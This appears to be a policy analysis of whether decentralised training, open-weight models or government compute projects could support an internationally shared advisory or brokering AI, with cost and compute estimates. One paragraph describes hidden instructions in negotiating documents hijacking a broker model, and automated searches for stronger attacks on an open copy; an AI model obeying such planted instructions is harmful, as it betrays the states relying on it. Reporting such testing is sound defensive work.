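In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. But they had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both rates continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes after

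ln 1,000 ÷ ln (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised training runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which implies a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. That would be around the middle of 2031.

More recent runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same as at the frontier, and at that rate the gap would not close. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold annual rate started from tiny experiments, which are easy to scale up. A project can grow from one server to 20 by recruiting a few more enthusiasts, but continuing at that rate for two more years would take 8,000 servers and require a whole industry.

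To estimate how far the growth could go, Epoch AI looks at two older networks. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network that fast could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and about 1/25 of that used for Grok 4. This estimate is optimistic for decentralised training, because it leaves no time for exchanging updates, and protein simulations need much less communication than training does.

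Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison. Its network pays people to run specialised machines, and Epoch AI values those machines and their buildings at about $30 billion. That could build an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much investment a decentralised network can attract. Epoch AI bases its valuation on the building costs of IREN, a company that mines bitcoin on an industrial scale. A training network that paid as well might attract companies like IREN more than it attracts people with a spare graphics card.

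From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that, with longer runs, the compute used for one model could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It estimates that growth could continue at the current rate for three to six years. That looks too long, because at 20-fold a year a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Even if decentralised training grew 5,000-fold before reaching its limit, frontier runs would still be about 20 times larger at that point, and the gap would then widen again. Decentralised models would also lose quality to compression and infrequent exchanges.

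Epoch AI's estimate of the present networks' speed may also be too high. It put Covenant's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The settings in the final paper imply a much lower speed. In each round of about 21 minutes, 17 participants processed 200 million tokens, which works out at 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a model of that size. At that rate, the frontier data centre would be more than 4,000 times faster.

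A network could in principle draw on the world's idle AI chips, and Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction of them may be idle for long periods. Their owners have less reason to offer them now than in 2025, since rental prices have risen and demand exceeds supply. Anyone with eight B200s can rent them out for cash, so a training network has to match that price, pay in tokens that people expect to gain value, or find participants who care about the project. Pluralis received join requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208. It turned requests away mostly because the run was full. But those are hundreds of machines, and a run the size of Grok 4's needs the equivalent of about 96,000 H100s for 100 days.

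Epoch AI therefore considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but unlikely this decade. The arithmetic here supports that conclusion and, if anything, makes catching up look harder. Such a network couldn't produce an enforcer that had to match the best models, but it might produce an adviser if a model of GPT-4's generation were good enough and the network grew to the size of Folding@home at its peak.

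Even the adviser would need machines to run on after training. A million agents for governments and institutions would take about 25,000 H100e around the clock, while Covenant's participants had perhaps 300 between them. Pooled machines could do more if they started from a model someone else had already trained. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a way to adapt open-weight models on consumer graphics cards over slow connections. The method was over 40 times faster than adapting them without compression and produced equally good models.

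## Could it be built from openly released models?

A project doesn't have to train its own model, because several companies give good ones away. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on a broad index of capability. Other measurements put open models up to ten months behind. Even a model that far behind is good enough for an adviser and probably for an allocator. But the project would still need chips to run the model, and it would rely on companies like Moonshot to keep publishing new models.

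### What comes with the weights

A closed model runs on machines that its developer chooses, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can change the model, shut it down or refuse a customer. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.2, its top model, before 9 November 2027. That guarantees the model for only a year after its release, which is less time than most treaties last.

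Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have copied it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists other benefits. Whoever holds the weights can run the model privately, adapt it to a task and pay only for the computing. Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

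Open weights would also make a coordinating AI easier to check. Forty states that share a broker could each keep a copy of its model, confirm that all the copies were identical, and give their own copy the same documents to see whether it proposed a similar deal. With a closed model, they would have to trust the developer about which model had produced the proposal. They would learn much less from reading the weights directly, since researchers can only partly interpret them.

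A release of weights doesn't include the next version of the model, and most developers keep the training data private. A state that suspected a model of favouring the developer's home government could test its answers but couldn't check the data it was trained on. Some licences also limit what people may do with the weights. Epoch AI's database, for example, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted but the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted.

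Openness also helps anyone who wants to manipulate the system. A broker reads documents from parties with a motive to deceive it, and those documents can contain hidden instructions that hijack the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 against such attacks using emails, calendar events and documents. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks worked. When CAISI used an automated search to develop stronger attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. A state with its own copy of the broker's model could run such a search unnoticed for months.

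### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of many recalculations of the index, each using a random sample of the benchmark results. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raised the average lag to six months.

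AISI's figure of four to seven months covers only hacking skills. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites, with five attempts at each. The seven-month estimate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model that Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, but it may be the better guide for a coordinating AI, which would also have to carry out plans with many steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar comparison for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

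*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed.

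All of these comparisons depend on the benchmarks used. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* separates public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, from private ones. It sets a series of target scores for 17 benchmarks and measures how long open models took to reach each target after a closed model first did. The delay was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

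| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, broad index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, broad index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI, ECI, January–May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, overall capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking only, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
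| *how far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | Various | 4–6 |
| *how far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | Various | 8–10 |

CAISI's results suggest the same. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers of open models may be training on public test questions or close imitations of them. But PortBench is also much harder, and the best models already score so high on GPQA Diamond that it hardly separates them.

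Some errors make the gap between open and closed models look larger than it is. Outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores, and closed developers have had access to parts of two of the private benchmarks. But Epoch AI notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, so public comparisons leave out some of the most capable ones. The real gap is probably closer to six to eight months than to three.

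It's unclear whether the gap is growing. On hacking, it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, and according to the LessWrong post, the gap has grown since January 2025. A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improve in that time. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks open models are fewer months behind than before, but that more progress now happens each month.

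These lags hardly matter for an adviser, because a model that matches the closed frontier of spring 2026 is far better than the GPT-4-class model that pooled training might one day produce. Any of them would be a problem for an enforcer that had to outwit the best AI in the world.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three explanations for how developers with so little compute stay within months of the frontier.

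Trailing developers might invent better algorithms, but Ho doubts that this gives them an edge, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Trailing developers might also copy the leaders' ideas. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But training a copy takes months, during which the leaders advance further, and the leaders can also copy ideas from others.

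Ho finds the remaining explanation the most convincing, which is that they train their models on the output of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The table shows what happened when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models.

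| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill at maths but did little better than guessing on the science questions, which have four possible answers each. A coordinating AI needs broad knowledge of law, trade and geography, so it might lose more ability at that size than a maths tutor would.

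Ho tentatively estimates that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one. The rest of the shortage may show up as weaknesses that benchmarks miss. A joint British and American test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

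So the best open models probably get part of their quality from closed ones that run on the large operators' machines. Frontier developers could limit this by keeping their strongest models from the public, and they have begun to. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that pass its checks and to some business customers. The underlying model is still on general sale, so this restriction does little to stop distillation, much less than withholding a whole generation of models would.

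### Who gives models away, and for how long?

Chinese companies, mainly Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. In the United States, Nvidia and Reflection AI released open models in October. The best American open model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, so a project built on it would still depend on a hyperscaler for the model's next version.

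These companies change their policies on open release. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But in April 2026 Meta offered its new Muse Spark model only as a service, though it planned to release open versions eventually. Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max in November. The Chinese search company Baidu went in the other direction and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1.

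Developers have a stronger commercial reason to stop releasing their weights as their models improve. A developer that gives away its weights lets every cloud company sell the same model, and it may have little other income. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, while investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, presumably because they expect it to charge customers for much more. Nvidia has a more lasting reason to publish models, since people who run them need chips.

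Governments might also intervene. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so AISI describes releasing a model with dangerous abilities as an irreversible risk. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models so far, but that could change if someone used an open model in a serious attack.

If every developer stopped releasing open models tomorrow, a project would still have the models it had already downloaded. An adviser could run on one of them for years. The project could improve the model with further training, but it would have to pay for that itself.

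### What a worldwide service would cost

The light service described earlier gives 8 billion people 10,000 tokens a day each. At $2 per million tokens, it would cost

8 × 10⁹ × 10,000 × 365 ÷ 10⁶ × $2 ≈ $58 billion a year

or about $7.30 per person. That is roughly a quarter of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. At the same price, a million agents for governments and institutions would cost about $3 billion a year.

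The $2 is an assumption, and actual prices vary enormously.

| Basis for the price | Per million tokens | Light service, per year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's hacking test | $0.01 | $0.35 billion |
| GLM-5.2 in the same test | $0.46 | $13 billion |
| Renting 460,000 H100e at $4.50 an hour | $0.62 | $18 billion |
| Assumption used here | $2 | $58 billion |
| Qwen4-Max, output | $4.50 | $131 billion |
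| Claude Fable 5.2, output | $40 | $1.2 trillion |

The lowest two figures understate the cost of the service. AISI counted all the tokens in each run, while the count for the light service includes only the tokens that the model writes. Most of the tokens AISI counted were probably input that the model had already read, for which developers charge very little. Anthropic, for instance, charges $8 per million tokens for new input to Fable 5.2 and $0.20 for stored input.

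The rental figure assumes that the chips are busy around the clock. Keeping half of them free for peaks would double it to about $36 billion, so $2 leaves a reasonable margin for staff, networks and longer inputs. But $2 would not be enough for a service as good as ChatGPT was in 2025. If such a service needed 7 million H100e, an estimate based on OpenAI's fleet, the rent alone would be about $276 billion a year.

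### Where it would run

A project that uses open weights can run the same model on Amazon's machines one month and CoreWeave's the next, or on both at once, so no single host can end the service by refusing it. Small systems benefit most from this. A million institutional agents would need about 3% of the compute that CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, while the light service would need over half of it, and CoreWeave has already promised most of its capacity to others.

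When a system is spread across hosts, one host can run the model slightly wrong without anyone noticing, and two states could then get different answers from the same broker. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, it first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to guard against such errors. A coordinating AI would need checks like this regularly on every host.

The largest open models don't fit on ordinary computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Smaller models do run on local machines, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. A ministry could therefore run a negotiating adviser on its own computer, and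 no operator could cut it off. It is harder to decide where to run the broker between ministries, since every party has to trust whoever owns the machine.

Public supercomputers are another option, and one service already combines them with commercial hosts. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, gives people around the world free web access to Apertus, an open-source model built in Switzerland, and to other open models. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, lists where a request to Apertus may be processed: Amazon's cloud in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway, AI Singapore, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. If one of them withdrew, the others could in principle keep running the model.

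Taylor and Tan work on public AI and are enthusiastic about the project, but they give no numbers for its users, chips or tokens. There is no sign that it operates near the scale of the light service. They accept that countries outside the United States and China still have to catch up with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both models from 2025, and they propose a multinational laboratory to do it. Apertus answers people's questions but doesn't settle anything between them, so it isn't a coordinating AI. It does show that public and commercial hosts in several countries can share the work of running one model.

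### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from there. The site has over 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

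The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI models reach their users, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may lead to no action. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to the whole industry and won't require Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

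If Nvidia broke that promise, it could make models tuned for rival chips harder to find, or display its own models more prominently on the site. It couldn't affect copies already downloaded, and developers could publish new models elsewhere. Even Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard disk, taking up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A project that kept its own copies would lose little, and it would still depend much more on Nvidia for chips than for downloads.

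## Could governments build it themselves?

South Korea is building a public-private data centre that could run a million AI agents for governments and institutions. Japan is planning one almost four times as powerful, and the European Union wants up to seven that would eventually be larger still. Governments can therefore afford the machines for an adviser, and probably for a modest allocator. But none of these projects would match a frontier developer, almost all of their chips will probably be American, and each is meant to serve users in its own country or bloc.

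### What governments have ordered

The smallest of the three is South Korea's National AI Computing Center, where construction began in August 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* puts the total investment at 2.5 trillion won, or around $1.7 billion. The company set up to build the centre has 400 billion won of capital, 29% of it public. The centre is due to have 15,000 AI chips by 2028, and Edaily reports that some capacity will be available in 2027. Money Today (2026) adds that 15,000 is only a target and that the government hasn't chosen a chip. The original proposal assumed Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. If the centre uses Blackwell chips, 15,000 of them would equal about 38,000 H100e, at the rate of about 2.5 H100e per chip implied by the SpaceX lease to Google. A million institutional agents would need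 25,000 H100e.

The centre is part of a larger programme. In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that over 260,000 of its chips would go to South Korea. Most were for companies such as Samsung, but the government was to deploy over 50,000 through the centre and three Korean cloud companies.

Japan's project belongs to Noetra, a new company with 44 investors, including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. It will use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in a 140-megawatt data centre, according to NVIDIA (2026). A gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips provides roughly a million H100e, so 140 megawatts would provide about 140,000, and probably more because Rubin should do more work per watt. With 140,000 H100e, Noetra could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 70 days.

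The Japanese government has set aside ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) for the programme. TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* reports that this could rise to ¥1 trillion over five years, subject to annual reviews. The same article puts the price of the chip racks alone at $1.9–2.7 billion, so the initial money might not cover them. According to Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure*, Noetra wants to finish its first model by March 2027 but doesn't expect to open the data centre until June 2028. It will therefore have to train that model on other machines.

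The EU's project is much larger and less certain. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centres. The minimum sizes are multiples of the 25,000 processors that Agence Europe gives for Europe's most powerful existing AI centre. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes two lots, each with two phases. Up to four medium-sized sites start with as many processors as that centre and then triple their capacity. Up to three large sites start with about twice as many processors and end with at least four times as many. If the EU fills all seven places, the minimums are

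4 × 25,000 + 3 × 50,000 = 250,000 chips in phase one

4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 chips in phase two

The phase-two sizes match the 75,000 and 100,000 chips per site in Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

The table's figures for the European and Korean chips use the Blackwell conversion rate and an estimated one gigawatt of power per million H100e. If the European sites used Rubin chips instead, their H100e totals would at least double.

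| Project | Chips | H100e | Power | Money | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, national centre | 15,000 | 38,000 | about 40 MW | 2.5 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) | 2027, in part |
| Japan, Noetra | 27,500 | at least 140,000 | 140 MW | $2.4 billion so far | June 2028 |
| EU, phase one | 250,000 | 630,000 | about 0.6 GW | €2 billion of public money, plus private investment | around mid-2028 |
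| EU, both phases | 600,000 | 1.5 million | about 1.5 GW | €30 billion ($35 billion), public and private | no firm date |

The EU's seven sites, at 1.5 million H100e in total, would have slightly less computing power than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If the world total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 200 million H100e by mid-2028, and the EU sites would have around 1% of it.

That is still enough to train a large model. The tender reportedly requires computing power to be split evenly between training and running models. If the training half worked on one job, it could complete in about a month a run of the size that outsiders guess for the largest models of 2026. Having seven separate sites wouldn't rule this out, since Google's decentralised training methods allow for distant data centres. But the sites will sell computing time to many users, and nobody has proposed using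 them all for one model.

### Europe's missing money

The EU has repeatedly postponed the deadline for bids, which was originally 12 November 2026. Three weeks before that date, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that nobody had bid and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. Bidders often wait until the last moment, so the lack of bids at that stage is weak evidence of low interest. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the tender, then gave bidders for medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed the time to complete their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that by the end of November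 the deadline for the large sites had moved again, to 30 December.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable". In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), she says the Commission had expected four or five interested groups but heard from 77, with 60 possible locations. Interest is evidently high, but the projects also need funding. Virkkunen hopes they can start within a year.

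The EU offers each medium-sized site up to €100 million in phase one and €400 million in phase two, and each large site twice as much. Its own contribution is therefore

phase one: 4 × €0.1 billion + 3 × €0.2 billion = €1 billion

phase two: 4 × €0.4 billion + 3 × €0.8 billion = €4 billion

Member states are to match these sums, bringing public funding to €10 billion. Only the first €1 billion from the EU is secure. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which member states haven't agreed on. Bidders have to plan for a site three or four times the size of Europe's largest with public funding secure only for the first phase.

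The €30 billion total also looks too low. If a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion and powers 400,000 Blackwell chips, each chip costs about $95,000, including its share of the building. The phase-two minimum of 600,000 chips would then cost $57 billion, or about €49 billion. Public money would cover about a fifth of that, but the Commission has reportedly promised 34%. Falling prices could narrow the difference, although chips are scarce and each new generation usually costs more per chip.

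Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports interviews with three participants in the bidding, who doubt there are enough customers. Few European companies want to train their own models. Industry experts in the same article estimate that 30% of demand is for training models and 70% for running them, which doesn't fit the required even split. The participants have reason to sound pessimistic because they are negotiating over subsidies, but their complaint about demand is plausible. A coordinating AI would mostly need capacity for running models, so the gigafactories' likely surplus of training capacity would suit it badly.

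### Which kind of independence do they buy?

The known European bidders are mainly telecoms companies. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists a Spanish group led by Telefónica, a French group that includes Orange and Iliad, and a Nordic and Baltic group that would spread its machines across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The Nordic and Baltic group includes Nscale, a British neocloud. None of these bidders is a hyperscaler, so a system on their machines could be independent of the hyperscalers in ownership and hosting.

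The EU's AI gigafactories would depend on American hardware. When the European Commission opened the tender, it had already signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure that bidders could get hardware. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that these letters followed a trade deal with the United States. The opening date of the gigafactories, which the EU calls "sovereign" infrastructure, depends on whether American companies are willing and allowed to deliver.

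Some national projects also leave the hosting to outside companies. OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates gets the buildings, the jobs and a shorter network connection to the machines, but a coordinating AI there would run inside a hyperscaler's operation.

| Project | Ownership | Hosting | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, national centre | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
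| Japan, Noetra | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU gigafactories | Yes, with the known bidders | Yes, with the known bidders | No |
| Stargate UAE | Possible for a tenant's own system | No | No |

South Korea has the best chance of improving its supply position because it has memory makers and Samsung's foundry. But the foundry is far behind TSMC, and running a model requires processors as well as memory.

### A $500 billion laboratory

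These projects let researchers and companies use AI chips, but none is an attempt to build the best model in the world. In *The Moonshot*, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) works out what such an attempt would take. He wrote the essay in June, just after a US export-control order had led Anthropic to suspend its best models. He argues that the best AI systems may give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the US government may be too erratic for allies to rely on access to them. If both are true, he concludes, other countries need a frontier system of their own.

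No "middle power", meaning a substantial country other than the United States and China, could pay for this alone. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would join reliably because they depend on American security guarantees. Each member would irreversibly commit most of its money, staff and machines, because the United States would have a strong incentive to offer a member a better deal for leaving.

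He bases the plan on Airbus, the European aircraft maker that governments backed when no national company could compete with Boeing. Governments would take on the early risk and own the resulting company, which would otherwise work like an American AI laboratory. Senior officials from each country would handle the politics and stay out of the research.

| Item in Leicht's estimate, over four years | Billion dollars |
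|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters and industry on side, for example with cheaper electricity | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented machines and public supercomputers until the new sites open | 25 |
| Electricity, power stations and grid | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

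Leicht rounds this to $500 billion and warns that his numbers could be off by a lot, as some are. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to only $3–5 billion over four years. The compute estimate matters more in a budget of this size. The chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, which would cost $190–230 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, so Leicht has included a generous premium for inexperience and for buying in a crowded market.

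It is unclear whether 5–6 gigawatts would be enough. If OpenAI and Anthropic equally share the capacity that Broadcom has arranged for them, each will have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Leicht argues that his project could need less than an American laboratory because it would have few customers at first. OpenAI has been using about half its compute for research, which would be 5 gigawatts out of 10, so his figure seems about right for 2028. But a four-year project that began in 2026 would finish in 2030, and the laboratories have been growing three- or fourfold a year. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of launch, before all the chips have arrived.

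The chips are also the weakest point politically, because the United States could refuse to export them. Leicht notes that it might even be more willing to sell to China than to allies, since cutting China off pushes it to develop its own chip industry, which allies seem less likely to manage. He proposes a "coercion shield": if Washington cut off the project's chips, the members would withhold supplies that American AI needs, such as ASML's lithography machines and, if South Korea joined, memory. Nvidia would then have a strong interest in lobbying for the project.

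This threat has some force, since ASML has no competitor. But the part involving memory chips depends on a country that Leicht expects to stay out. TSMC could also keep making chips with the lithography machines it already has, so American buyers might not feel an embargo for some time. When they did, the project would run short of chips too, because its own come from the same factories.

Leicht thinks the project will not happen because there is too little money and political will. He is equally dismissive of a cheaper "fast-follower", a laboratory that stays a few months behind the best models. He argues that if the United States restricts access to those models, a follower can no longer learn from them, and a second-best model is no use anyway. If it doesn't, buying American models is cheaper. This argument is strong for a country that fears military or economic defeat, but weaker for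 an adviser shared by forty states. Those states would want a model that is good enough and that no outsider can withdraw, even if better American models were on sale.

### Bargaining power instead of parity

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends that middle powers build enough capacity to bargain with rather than race for parity, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as big training runs, computing sites and testing, and each would control how it uses the results. They would still buy American chips and use Chinese open-weight models where that was safe. The aim is to prevent any single supplier or government from stopping their most important systems.

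The essay recommends focusing the effort on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. Its preferred starting point is Noetra's robotics work. China is a strong competitor even there, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the essay advises against competing on price.

Governments would create the market by promising to buy. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building works. One percent of that would be €20 billion every year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Most public purchasing has little to do with AI, though, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers. The essay suggests using the national security exceptions to those rules.

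Bargaining power is expensive as well. According to Brookings, a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's laboratory, while existing European and national funding instruments could provide tens of billions. Half of the Brookings programme would still leave its members with some data centres, spare chips and software that can move between clouds, whereas Leicht considers half a frontier laboratory worthless for its purpose.

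Leicht and Brookings also disagree about leverage. American companies need lithography systems, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Leicht would have governments threaten to withhold these supplies. Brookings would have them point out the mutual dependence without making threats, because threats would provoke the confrontation governments want to avoid. That is more prudent, but it leaves governments with few options if Washington restricts access to chips anyway. The Brookings essay also proposes stockpiles, more efficient models and regional chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus, but acknowledges that these would not close the gap in compute.

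Both proposals use Airbus as their example of success. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud and data system. Airbus had capital, a company responsible for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X's association wrote standards but never produced a competitor to the hyperscalers. A coordinating AI designed by forty governments could easily fail the same way, if they agreed on interoperability standards but put nobody in charge of running the servers.

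The Brookings programme is more than enough for a coordinating AI that only gives advice. South Korea's centre alone has enough chips, open-weight models already exist, and portable software would let members move the system if a host withdrew. Governments would need something like Leicht's laboratory only if the AI also had to enforce decisions.

### China's separate supply

China is the only country outside the United States that has large AI developers, leading open-weight models and its own AI chips. A Chinese coordinating AI could be independent of the American operators in ownership and hosting, and partly in supply.

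China could build it only partly on its own, because Chinese companies still use many Nvidia chips, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes its chips with older ASML machines. Chinese companies also had little computing power, equivalent to just over 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Brookings cites an estimate of $12.4 billion for private AI investment in China in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs.

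China could still run an adviser. A million institutional agents would take about 2.5% of the computing power its companies owned at the end of 2025, and they could use a model from Moonshot or Z.ai. The light worldwide service would take nearly half. Training models that keep up with the American frontier for years would be much harder with this supply, although distillation has so far kept Chinese developers within months of it.

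For everyone else, such a system would replace one set of large operators with another. Brookings expects that regulators and security services in many countries would refuse a Chinese controller in a critical system at any price. Presumably they would also object to a Chinese broker that handles states' confidential negotiating positions, and Beijing would object to an American one.

### Two clubs

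Each of the two powers has also organised a group of countries around AI. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June after France initially objected. China's counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, began in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

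The United States may not accept that. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft calls the Pax Silica declaration a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is weak evidence of settled policy, because it is undated, Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it, and the department declined to comment.

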